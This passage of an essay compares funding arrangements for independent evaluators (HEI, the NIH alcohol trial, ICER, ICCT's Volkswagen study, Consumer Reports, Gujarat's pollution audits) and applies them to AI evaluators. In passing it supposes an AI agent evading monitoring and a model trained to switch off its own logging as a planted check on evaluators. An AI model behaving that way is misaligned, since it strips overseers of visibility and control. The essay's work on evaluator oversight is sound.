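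As in the immigration experiment, analysts got different answers from the same data. Krewski's version has the advantage that critics helped shape the questions and a separate committee reviewed the answers. But HEI both organised the reanalysis and published the 2009 study, so someone who distrusts HEI will not count them as independent confirmations.

The field is also small. Michael Jerrett, a member of Krewski's team in 2000, sat on HEI's Review Committee in 2025. He is well qualified, but a body that funds a large part of its field will struggle to recruit reviewers it has never funded. HEI has this problem even though its sponsors disagree.

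### How alcohol money got round a foundation

NIH planned the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial to find out whether a daily drink protects against heart disease and diabetes. The trial was led from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers would assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over, at raised risk of heart disease, to have one drink a day or none. NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA) committed $20 million over ten years, and other sources committed $67.7 million, according to BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018). Public money was less than a quarter of the total. Healio (2018) named the private funders as Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard.

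The companies gave their money to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate body that collects private donations for NIH's work. The foundation was supposed to act as a firewall between the companies and the research.

But NIAAA staff had been dealing with the companies long before the foundation had any money to protect. Contacts began in 2013, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). The official review, quoted by MDedge, described "frequent email correspondence" among senior NIAAA staff, industry representatives and selected scientists, including the trial's eventual leader, before the foundation became involved. A company that could discuss the trial with the people planning it before deciding whether to pay didn't need to send instructions through the foundation.

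NIAAA staff also undermined the competition for the grant. Two or three scientists who later led the trial contributed to the structure and content of the call for applications while staff were writing it. NIAAA did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where outsiders might have questioned how well it suited those applicants.

### What the official reviews found

After a press report in March 2018, NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered two reviews. The first, by a working group of his advisers, found that the early contacts with industry cast doubt on whether the planning was impartial, and that staff had effectively steered the money to a scientist they had already chosen (NIH, 2018). The group also worried that the trial might not be able to detect harm from drinking. The second review, by NIH's management office, found that a small number of NIAAA employees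 had broken the rules on soliciting gifts, according to The Hospitalist.

The trial's design meant it could detect a benefit to the heart and miss an increase in cancer, even if nobody falsified anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain cancer developed during the trial in 2 per cent of the 3,900 people told not to drink and 2.2 per cent of the 3,900 told to drink. That would be 78 cases against about 86. Even if alcohol had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about half of such trials, so the result wouldn't show whether alcohol raised the risk of that cancer. Heart attacks would be far more common because the participants were chosen for their heart risk, which would make an effect on the heart easier to detect.

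The trial began enrolling participants in February and had 105 when NIH suspended enrolment on 10 May, according to The Hospitalist. On 15 June Collins's advisers voted unanimously to end the trial and he agreed, Scientific American reported. He doubted that the results would have "sufficient credibility to influence anybody's decision-making". MPR News (2018) also quoted George Koob, whose institute had helped to fund the trial, calling it "irrevocably damaged". Beth Israel Deaconess said it took the findings seriously, but described the lead investigator, Kenneth Mukamal, as an experienced researcher who had led dozens of important studies, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

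The trial spent $11.8 million of the private donations but never produced results, so nobody can say whether they would have been biased. The reviews established that the process was compromised and raised doubts about the design. Collins's statement about credibility was a prediction, and no one measured how far public trust had fallen.

NIH's reviewers found no fault with the foundation's written agreement for the trial. It could control how the companies' money was used, but it could not undo conversations from years earlier. Disclosure was also inconsistent. The foundation's website named the five companies, but the public trial registry named only NIAAA as the sponsor.

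NIH responded by adding questions about earlier contacts with donors to the form staff use to propose partnerships. It also decided that its own staff must make final decisions on a trial's design, and that outside scientists should not help write calls for applications. It planned to keep a central record of partnerships it had refused for reasons such as reputation, so that a company could not take a rejected offer to another part of NIH.

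### Why HEI lasted and the alcohol trial did not

The vehicle makers were already paying HEI for research in general when Harvard offered HEI the Six Cities data. The alcohol companies paid for one trial, knowing what question it would ask and that one possible answer would be worth a great deal to them. AI evaluators face the same choice between general and project grants. A donor such as Margit Doyle has more influence if she can hear Hollin's plans for a particular test before she decides whether to fund it.

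HEI also ran a genuinely competitive selection process and let critics help supervise the work. Scientists who expected the alcohol trial to miss harms such as cancer could have improved its design if they had been given a similar role.

The five alcohol companies compete for customers, but all of them would have gained from proof that a daily drink is healthy, so having five donors was little better than having one. Public money didn't provide a check either, because NIAAA's staff wanted the trial to go ahead and needed the companies to pay for most of it. Government money balances industry money only if the officials in charge of it have different interests from the companies, or are at least willing to lose their support.

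Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference mattered. If the donors had included an opponent of the alcohol industry, that donor might have exposed the early emails sooner, but might also have known nothing about them. HEI's separate committees might have worked fairly well even with a single sponsor.

### Do opposed sponsors keep each other honest?

The argument for opposed sponsors is that each discourages bias towards the other. Suppose HEI gets $5 million a year from EPA and $5 million from the vehicle makers. If it slants a report towards one sponsor, it may lose the other's half. Each sponsor also has experts who will look for the errors that favour the other.

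Now suppose that Hollin gets $4 million from Doyle and $6 million from ten donors who share her fear of AI. Overstating a danger would not threaten any of that money, because none of the eleven donors has a reason to object. A pooled fund would not change this if all its contributors shared a cause.

The argument works only if each sponsor provides enough money that its departure would hurt. Recent accounts from the Health Effects Institute (HEI) show how easily that can change. EPA's grants for the core air pollution programme fell from $4.30 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.22 million the following year, while industry contributed about $5.25 million in each year. If all the industry money went to the same programme, EPA's share fell from 45 per cent to 30 per cent. HEI has also changed how it describes itself, from "balanced funding" in an older description that is still on one of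 its pages to "joint funding" by early 2026.

Some of the fall may be due to timing, because EPA awarded a new five-year grant in September 2025. That grant is worth $15 million, compared with $25 million for 2015 to 2020, so EPA's yearly contribution has fallen by 40 per cent before inflation. However, EPA also paid HEI $5.14 million for energy research in the year to June 2025. Including that payment, EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's total income.

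HEI's government funding has therefore survived, though the core programme gets less of it. The government has formally committed the full $15 million, according to the grant record. But President Trump's 2027 budget request would halve EPA's budget if Congress passed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lee Zeldin clashes with Democrats over climate change and public health* (2026). HEI has little in reserve, since its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025.

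For joint funding to be credible, the sponsors must also want different results, and whether they still do may now be a bigger problem than the money. EPA's listed goals for the new grant include "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" as well as clean air. In January 2026, EPA announced that it would stop counting the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). An agency that wants looser rules has less reason to complain if HEI understates the harm from exhaust, and the vehicle makers would have none.

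The two sponsors could then favor the same answers, as the alcohol companies and NIAAA's staff did. EPA still has some interest in evidence of harm, because the Clean Air Act requires it to base its national limits on public health. There is no sign that HEI has softened its findings, but its study on exhaust rules and newborn babies came out in February 2025, before most of these changes could have had any effect. If EPA and the industry come to want the same answers, HEI will have to rely on its board and committees.

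HEI already runs one programme whose funders have no obviously opposing interests. Global Initiatives studies air pollution around the world with support from the Clean Air Fund, UNICEF, the World Bank and Coefficient Giving (also Epoch AI's largest donor), all of which presumably want cleaner air. In October 2025 the programme estimated that air pollution had contributed to about one in eight deaths worldwide in 2023.

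That estimate may be sound. If independent scientists checked a sample of the programme's reports and found them as accurate as HEI's jointly funded work, that would suggest that the committees and HEI's reputation matter more than the balance between sponsors. This comparison would be useful to AI evaluators, which have donors of the first kind and few of the second.

Balanced funding can discourage HEI from favouring one side, but it does not make HEI more willing to displease both. Neither sponsor will object if HEI ignores a question that both would rather avoid. Both may also be content with a report that finds mixed evidence and calls for more research, since it embarrasses neither.

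### Could AI evaluators find opposed sponsors?

Hollin could copy HEI's funding by asking Doyle to split its costs equally with someone who campaigns against licensing AI. Persuading that person to pay would be hard. Vehicle makers had reason to support HEI because EPA was going to regulate exhaust anyway, and they would do better if it relied on evidence they could trust. Someone who opposes licensing may prefer no agreed evidence, since legislators who are unsure about the danger may do nothing. Laws such as the Illinois audit requirement could weaken that incentive by making some oversight certain.

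AI companies would also have to give up some control. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. HEI's sponsors provide the money and influence the topics, but HEI chooses the scientists and draws the conclusions.

Hollin could still copy the way HEI ran the reanalysis, even if all its donors agreed with Doyle. For a disputed finding, it could appoint an opponent of licensing to the supervising panel and take comments on the analysis plan from both sides before anyone saw results. A second team with the same confidential access could then check the calculations and try other methods. Norwell might refuse to allow that access. Harvard and the ACS agreed to allow it after Congress, the industry and EPA had all pressured them.

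## How have other evaluators fared when their donors also funded campaigns?

Most AI evaluators have nothing like HEI's balance of funding from car makers and regulators, so evaluators whose backers openly want a particular policy are a closer comparison. Three organisations outside AI have worked for years under suspicion because of their ties to advocacy. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) judges whether drug prices match the drugs' benefits, and its main donor also funds a campaign for cheaper drugs. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) studies vehicle emissions and gets money from foundations that support environmental campaigns. Consumer Reports raises the same problem without a shared funder, because it both tests products and lobbies for new laws.

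### ICER and the Arnolds' money

Steven Pearson, an ethicist at Harvard Medical School, founded ICER in 2006. It has no legal power over prices. For each drug it reviews, ICER estimates how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the drug adds, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. It then publishes the range of prices at which each extra QALY would cost between $100,000 and $150,000 (Fletcher-Louis, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the Influence of ICER Reports on U.S. Payer Decision Making*). If a drug gave the average patient half a QALY and changed no other medical costs, the range for the whole treatment would be $50,000 to $75,000.

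The Texas billionaires John and Laura Arnold began funding ICER in 2015. Arnold Ventures (2016), their philanthropic organisation, reports a first commitment of $5.2 million, and ICER (2017) announced a further $13.9 million over three years. Together these match the $19.1 million total in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire Couple Greased the Skids for Nancy Pelosi’s Drug-Pricing Bill* (2019). ICER depended on the Arnolds' foundation for 69 per cent of its funding in 2019, according to Advisory Board's *ICER 101* (2019), compared with Hollin's 40 per cent from Margit Doyle.

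The Arnolds also paid for a campaign. Patients for Affordable Drugs, founded by the cancer patient David Mitchell, started with $500,000 from the Arnolds' foundation and $75,000 from Mitchell and his wife, according to Fierce Pharma's *Billionaire pharma-pricing activist, an early ICER backer, funds new patient group's campaign*. By late 2019 the group had received $13 million from Arnold Ventures and a related non-profit. It spent $10 million on commercials in the 2018 elections, attacking candidates whom drug companies backed. John Arnold told the reporter that politicians who served the industry should face "consequences".

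The campaign group, Patients For Affordable Drugs, still depends on the same donor. Arnold Ventures gave $455,000, or 51 per cent, of the about $884,000 of income the group itemises for 2024. Another $350,000 came through Fidelity Charitable, which passes on other people's gifts, so outsiders can't tell whose money it was.

ICER may have become less dependent on the Arnold foundation. A consultant to drug companies who writes the newsletter Cost Curve searched the foundation's tax filings and found a seven-figure grant to ICER in 2021 but none in 2022 or 2023. The foundation often makes multi-year grants, so the gap doesn't mean the money had stopped. ICER's *Sources of Funding* (2026) lists Arnold Ventures as one of three significant funders in the year to June 2026.

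### Attacks on the donor and attacks on the method

Early critics accused ICER of working for insurers, who save money when drugs are cheaper. ICER (2016) replied that 70 per cent of its income came from foundations, 17 per cent from drug makers, and 9 per cent from health plans and groups of doctors and hospitals. In its first three years, its largest funder had been the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies finance. By 2020 that council was regularly criticising ICER in the press.

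In 2016, PhRMA, the drug companies' main trade group, called ICER's model "systematically biased against continued progress," according to BioPharma Dive. By 2019 it was openly questioning ICER's objectivity because of the Arnolds' money and complaining that John Arnold was less a philanthropist than a funder of lobbying and political campaigns. PhRMA had a point about the campaigns, but it had itself spent $463 million in 2018 on lobbying, grants, salaries and advertising.

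Some of the apparent opposition from patients came from the drug industry. In 2020, Reuters investigated the groups attacking ICER and found that two had leaders who worked for Thorn Run Partners, a lobbying firm with nearly a dozen drug makers as clients. Six Californian veterans' groups had signed letters denouncing ICER's work with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Officials of those groups told Reuters that a drug industry lobbyist had written the letters. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, one of the groups led by a Thorn Run employee, denied acting for the industry.

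Patients and researchers also had objections to ICER that didn't depend on who funded it. Suppose that people with a severe disability rate their quality of life at half that of someone in full health. A drug that gives them an extra year without easing the disability then counts as half a QALY, so ICER's formula would justify only half the price it would for a drug that gives a healthy person an extra year. ICER conceded in 2016 that this could create an "ethical dilemma". Its reports now include a second measure that counts every added year equally. Sawhney and Thakur (2023) complained in *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* that ICER often lets poor data and weak assumptions into its models. Thakur works for the ALS Association, a charity for people with a fatal nerve disease.

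Criticism of ICER's method did more visible damage than criticism of its donor. CVS Health, which manages drug coverage for many American employers, had started a programme that let employers refuse to cover drugs if ICER judged them too expensive for the health benefits they provided. CVS scaled the programme back after a pressure campaign by the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, citing fierce criticism from patient groups. Those groups mostly argued that the QALY discriminates against sick and disabled people. In 2010, five years before the Arnolds first funded ICER, Congress had already barred Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from using the QALY to assess drug prices.

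The Arnolds' politics did cause trouble for some journalists they funded. The couple had granted Kaiser Health News $1.27 million specifically for reporting on drug prices. By late 2018 its editor had decided to stop taking money for such a narrow and political topic, though it still accepted general grants from the Arnolds. In 2014 the broadcaster WNET had returned $3.5 million that the couple had given for coverage of public pensions, another subject on which they campaigned. Both newsrooms objected to taking a campaigning donor's money for work on the donor's own subject. ICER could not have solved the problem by refusing only grants of that kind, because all its work was on the donor's subject.

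### What ICER's safeguards cover

ICER doesn't let drug makers or insurers pay for reviews. They pay dues to a separate forum, and ICER's *Current Supporters* (2026) says this money can fund only the forum's activities. ICER also publishes each draft for comment, revises it and takes it to a public meeting, where a committee of outside experts votes on the evidence.

ICER (2025) bars those committee members from serving if they or their household have received more than $25,000 from one health care company in the past year, or expect to in the next. For a particular review, the limit is $1,000 from the maker of the drug, the maker of a competing product or any company developing a treatment for the same disease. These rules are stricter than AEF-1, the AI evaluators' standard, because they also cover competitors and expected income. A rule on expected income could have covered the METR evaluator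 who was in job talks with Anthropic.

Committee members must also disclose opinions they have expressed in public. Draft reviewers must say whether a third party helped write their comments, which is a sensible requirement given how the Californian letters came about.

None of this applies to the Arnolds, because the policy defines a health care company as a drug or device maker, an insurer, a manager of drug benefits or one of their trade associations, and it puts no limits on charitable donors. ICER describes its income as coming from "non-profit foundations and other unbiased sources", but "unbiased" poorly describes a donor who was paying for election commercials about drug prices. ICER says that no funder influences its findings or its choice of drugs. The Arnolds have no formal part in that choice, since ICER takes suggestions for topics from the public and from a company that tracks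 new drugs. Readers still have to take ICER's word about informal pressure.

### Did ICER ever disappoint its donor?

In February 2018 Patients For Affordable Drugs announced in *New analysis shows CAR-T drug wildly overpriced* (2018) that Kymriah, a new cancer treatment from Novartis, was overpriced by at least $315,000. Mitchell had written the analysis with Aaron Kesselheim and others. Kesselheim ran the experiment on how doctors react to company funding, and his research team also had an Arnold grant. Six weeks later ICER (2018) reported that Kymriah and a similar treatment, Yescarta, seemed to be "priced in alignment with their clinical value".

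The result was awkward for the donor because one of its grantees had weakened another's case in the middle of a campaign. However, the two groups had answered different questions. The campaigners estimated what Novartis needed to charge to cover its costs and keep its usual profit, while ICER estimated what the treatment was worth to patients. A drug can be worth $475,000 to patients and cost far less to develop and make. ICER also gave the campaigners some help by warning that insurers could treat only 38 per cent of the patients eligible for Yescarta before spending passed ICER's affordability threshold.

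ICER had already found that the heart drug Entresto was so effective that its maker could have charged two or three times as much. Such cases show that ICER could publish findings its donor would not have chosen, but they don't show that its other findings were unbiased. By 2020 ICER had reviewed nearly 100 treatments and found only about a third fairly priced, even after discounts. A biased reviewer could produce a figure that low, but so could an honest one in a country where companies overcharge. To find out which explanation is right, someone would need to have a reviewer with no such donor assess the same drugs and compare the results.

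Drug companies had a strong motive to find mistakes in ICER's work, and ICER sometimes had to correct it. ICER withdrew a report on the arthritis drug Rinvoq a week after publishing it because some of the report's assumptions about treatment costs were wrong. If an evaluator hid its assumptions, its mistakes would have been harder to correct, and its critics would have had more reason to blame the donor for results they disliked.

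### Who kept using ICER's reports

The VA has used ICER's reports in price negotiations since 2017. According to ICER, the VA paid just under $21,500 a year for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, the top of ICER's range, when the list price was $26,500. In 2020 New York's Medicaid board, which oversees drug spending for the state's poorer residents, voted to demand an 80 per cent discount on a spinal muscular atrophy drug to match ICER's price. Companies have sometimes followed ICER's prices too. Novartis priced its gene therapy Zolgensma within ICER's range, though it may have done so because insurers were reading ICER's reports, regardless of whether it agreed with them.

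Two surveys have asked the people who decide what American health plans cover about ICER's reports. For one of them, Fletcher-Louis and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises drug companies, surveyed 20 of these people in 2024. Thirteen found ICER's reports very or extremely helpful, while none said the same of the drug makers' own economic models. Of the 19 who answered a question about what they valued in the reports, 18 chose "an independent perspective", and only two of the 20 said they worried about bias. These readers preferred an outside evaluator with a campaigning donor to a company's assessment of its own product.

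Necas, Stupecki and colleagues surveyed 51 such people the same year for *Payer Perspectives on ICER Evidence Reports*, and about three-quarters used the reports. Of the 51, 37 per cent said the reports supported broad access to a drug and 35 per cent said they led to restrictions.

Neither survey included a question about the Arnolds, and health plans are the readers most likely to forgive them, because health plans and the Arnolds both want lower prices. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a shared funder need not ruin an evaluator, but weaker evidence that it does not reduce trust.

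### How a small study caught Volkswagen

The ICCT's backers have included the ClimateWorks Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, which also give to environmental campaigners. A scandal about dirty diesel cars would suit those campaigners. But the ICCT started the study that exposed Volkswagen because it expected to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. Its staff knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but they expected the American versions to be clean because American limits were stricter.

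The ICCT invited bids for the work and chose a team at West Virginia University. In 2013 the team put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California, taking one to Seattle and back. A BMW mostly met the American limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The California Air Resources Board had also tested the cars in its laboratory, where both Volkswagens passed.

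The team published its results in May 2014, and the California board and EPA began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars to fix the software. The California board tested repaired cars the following spring and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve the company's next diesel models until it explained the difference between the laboratory and road results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the emission controls properly only during them. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

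By then, a critic who distrusted the ICCT's donors could ignore its study and rely on the regulators' tests. The regulators also wanted clean air, but they had approved these cars for sale, so exposing the cheating meant exposing their own failure to notice it. Volkswagen's admission is even stronger evidence, because it cost the company billions of dollars.

The Volkswagen case was also unusually easy to check. Nitrogen oxide emissions are a physical quantity, so two teams with decent equipment should get roughly the same reading. The university team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive a Passat, and regulators could block sales until the company answered their questions. ICER had none of these advantages. No instrument measures the right price of a drug, so even if another team repeated ICER's work perfectly, people would still argue about whether a QALY should be worth $100,000.

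### Consumer Reports and the car seats

Consumer Reports has tested products since 1936 and gets most of its money from subscribers. It buys its samples anonymously in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially good ones. It accepts no outside advertising and doesn't let companies use its ratings in theirs. These rules deal with manufacturers' influence but do little to stop its own opinions from affecting its ratings. It lobbies for tougher safety laws, so it has an obvious reason to find products unsafe.

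Consumer Reports has separated testing from lobbying mainly by giving them to different staff. For years it also used different names, publishing tests as Consumer Reports and lobbying as Consumers Union, but it now does both as Consumer Reports. The same leadership is responsible for both, so this separation is weaker than a firewall against an outside donor could be.

Consumer Reports said in January 2007 that most of the 12 infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes, some disastrously. An outside laboratory had run the side-impact tests, which were meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles an hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined the data and found that the conditions matched a crash at more than 70, which involves over three times as much energy. When the agency repeated the test at the intended speed, the seats stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew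 the article about two weeks after publishing it and asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong.

Nobody showed that Consumer Reports' lobbying caused the mistake, but the mistake favoured its cause, and that may have made the startling results easier to believe. The staff who might have caught the error all worked for an organisation that thought safety rules were too weak. The regulator, by contrast, had a reason to look for a flaw, because every one of those seats had passed its test and the article made its standard look dangerously lax. Consumer Reports survived the embarrassment, probably because it had a long record of careful tests and admitted the error quickly.

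### Why an opponent's replication counts for more

The Volkswagen and car seat cases suggest that replication can substitute for a neutral donor, as long as the second tester isn't hoping for the same result as the first.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Norwell's new agent can evade monitoring. Hollin leans towards alarm. It has a 90 per cent chance of reporting the danger if the danger is real, and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. After an alarming report from Hollin, the legislator should think the danger about 64 per cent likely, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) is about 0.64.

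Suppose a second evaluator with the same leaning repeats the test and agrees. If the two make their errors independently, the probability that the danger is real rises only to 76 per cent. Suppose instead that the second evaluator's donors oppose licensing and that it leans the other way, with a 60 per cent chance of reporting a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one. If it agrees with Hollin, the probability is about 96 per cent.

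These figures are invented, and in practice the errors would not be fully independent. If both evaluators used the same faulty test, their agreement would be very weak evidence. Both Volkswagens passed the California board's laboratory test, but for the same reason, that was not grounds to trust the cars.

Replicating a result also doesn't show that the question was well chosen. Volkswagen was cheating, but that doesn't show that diesel cars were the most important thing the ICCT could have studied. If an opponent confirmed Hollin's results, that wouldn't correct any imbalance in the dangers that Doyle pays Hollin to study.

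### Which of these can an AI evaluator match?

An evaluator can do nearly what the university team did with the Passat if an AI system is on public sale. Hollin could buy access to Norwell's agent through an ordinary account, as Consumer Reports buys a car seat, and publish its instructions to the agent, its scoring rules and the number of attempts. An evaluator whose donors oppose licensing could then run the same test. Both would need to test soon because Norwell can change or withdraw the agent at any time, unlike a 2013 Passat that has already been built. Hollin would also have to keep some test questions private, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, but it could show them to the other evaluator.

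Confidential systems matter most in METR's recent work, but assessments of them are much harder to repeat. Only a team that Anthropic lets in could repeat METR's assessment of the company. That team could keep the records confidential, as HEI's team did with the Harvard data. Ideally, someone other than Anthropic would choose the team.

The company itself can provide a partial check. Norwell would rather look safe, so if it confirmed an alarming finding by Hollin, that would be some evidence for the finding, though weaker than Volkswagen's admission. Readers would learn very little if it confirmed a reassuring one. An evaluator could therefore ask the company to state publicly which of the evaluator's factual findings it accepts, and readers should give most attention to the accepted findings that are unwelcome to the company. This would work less well where a frightening result also makes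 the product look impressive.

An evaluator can publish findings against its donor's cause without anyone's permission, except sometimes the company's. RAND, for example, published an experiment on biological attacks that had reassuring results. Readers can learn more from such findings if they also know which studies the evaluator began but never published. ICER announces each review before it has a result, so people would notice if a favourable one disappeared. Hollin could likewise list its planned tests in advance, leaving out the company's name if necessary.

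A record of accuracy takes longest to build. If Hollin reports that an agent can or cannot break into a well-defended network, events after the agent's release may show whether Hollin was right. Readers would learn more about Hollin's judgement from a few dozen such findings than from any statement about its donors. But evaluators also estimate the chance of catastrophes that have never happened, and a record on ordinary tasks would be only indirect evidence of how accurate those estimates are. If an evaluator says that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right, or the true chance may have been one in a million.

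## Can pooled fees or public money replace donors?

Retesting can catch an evaluator's mistakes no matter who paid for the first test. A more ambitious remedy is to change who pays, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they test or on donors with a cause. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists ran an experiment with auditors who check factories' pollution.

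### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor every year. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. People now propose similar rules for AI evaluators.

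The rules didn't work well in Gujarat, where each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $510 at the time), but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them into a new scheme with four changes:

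- **Random assignment:** the researchers matched auditors with plants by chance.
- **A central pool:** auditors got a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from money the researchers had raised.
- **Repeat checks:** other technical experts measured the pollution again after 20 per cent of the visits, usually within about a week. Auditors knew that this might happen.
- **Incentive pay:** in the second year, the most accurate third of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

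Under the old scheme, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat checks. Under the new scheme, the figures were 39 and 14 per cent, so auditors were still understating pollution at some plants, but much less often.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old-style audits wrongly reported that emissions were within the limit. The new scheme made false readings 80 per cent less likely, which would reduce that share to about 6 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28 per cent, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* adds that the cuts were mainly in water pollution.

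J-PAL reports that many of the same audit firms worked under both schemes and that the difference in accuracy was still there, so the new scheme didn't simply attract more honest firms. This makes the experiment much better evidence of influence than the comparisons of drug trials by sponsor.

However, the experiment can't show which change mattered, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them, along with a fee almost twice the usual price. Auditors may have become honest because they feared the repeat checks, in which case the plants could have gone on paying them. Or the higher fee may have been enough to cover the cost of the samples. The bonuses began only in the second year, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate their effect, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the checks were real.

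The plants also paid no fees into the pool. The researchers raised the money, partly from a research body backed by the Gates and Hewlett foundations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators, but it isn't evidence against donors. These donors had no obvious stake in the readings from any particular plant. If they had been campaigning to close the plants, the auditors might have made different mistakes.

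A separate part of the experiment roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty. AI evaluators could have the same problem, since an accurate report on a dangerous system may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

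In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed price. The plants still fund the audits, but they can no longer use the money to reward a lenient auditor.

Parts of this would be hard to copy for AI. More auditors volunteered for the experiment than it needed, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI systems. Bonuses for accuracy also require someone to know the right answer, and it is easier to check a smoke measurement than a finding about deception. To get around this, Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. For instance, engineers might train a model to switch off its own logging and see whether Hollin noticed.

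### Compulsory fees for overseeing auditors

American financial regulation already makes companies pay for independent oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit, oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and, according to Tech Policy Press, ignored signs of fraud.

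The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and listed companies and brokers must pay "accounting support fees" to cover it. A company that refuses faces legal action. Companies with a higher stock market value pay more. If the PCAOB needed $300 million from listed companies and Norwell accounted for 2 per cent of their combined market value, Norwell would owe about $6 million, regardless of what the PCAOB had found in the work of Norwell's auditor.

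These fees pay for the overseer, though, not the audits. A listed company still picks its auditor and pays it directly. The PCAOB is therefore a better model for checking evaluators than for funding them. Brundage and colleagues use it this way, proposing an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees to pay for the evaluations themselves. They cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the FDA's review of their products, although there the reviewer is a government agency.

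Compulsory fees protect an overseer from the companies that pay but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. That part of the bill did not become law.

### A compulsory fund for AI evaluations

The plan that Kalkar and colleagues propose for independent verification organisations has four main steps:

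1. **Designation:** an oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kinds of work. It does no evaluations itself.
2. **Collection:** a law makes AI companies pay in advance into a fund. A separately governed administrator runs the fund, and neither companies nor evaluators have any part in governing it. Each company's fee depends on how much evaluation its systems are likely to need.
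3. **Assignment:** evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the tests. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules judges whether the plans are technically adequate, then compares the costs of those that are. If several evaluators qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
4. **Payment:** the administrator pays in stages, when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment. The evaluator must have used certified staff and followed its plan, or justified any changes.

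Under this plan Norwell would pay for its evaluation without choosing Hollin. It could object to Hollin if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement. Hollin would have much less to fear from criticising Norwell, because Norwell would have no say over Hollin's next contract. Norwell might still withhold records. To prevent companies from passing that way, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding.

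The fund would pay evaluators nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The rule about failures is more unusual, and it is relevant to Margit Doyle because it stops the fund from giving evaluators a reason to be alarming. The administrator could pay evaluators without seeing their findings.

The plan also sets aside money for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks, and it may be the most valuable part of the plan, because the Gujarat experiment can't rule out that the repeat checks caused most of the improvement.

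The committee is a weaker point. Gujarat's software gives nobody discretion over who audits a plant, whereas committee members who shared Doyle's fears could sincerely prefer evaluators who shared them too. Members who wanted to avoid conflict might prefer evaluators who rarely upset companies. Choosing at random among the adequate bids would keep both preferences from affecting the choice, but it would also ignore past performance, which Kalkar and colleagues want to reward. The committee could compromise by giving evaluators with better records a higher chance of selection.

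The public might also see less than it does now. The plan would send the full findings to the company, the oversight body and, where necessary, regulators and courts, while the public would get only an assurance statement and anonymous, combined results. METR's redacted report on Anthropic contained more than that. Neutral funding is a poor substitute for letting outsiders check an evaluator's reasoning, but a legislature that adopted the plan could require both.

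Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs do not yet exist. They also work in the field the fund would pay, including through grants for new evaluators and methods, so they are not neutral about how much the fund should collect. But evidence from Gujarat gives a good deal of support to their idea of separating the payer from the person who picks the evaluator.

### A voluntary fund

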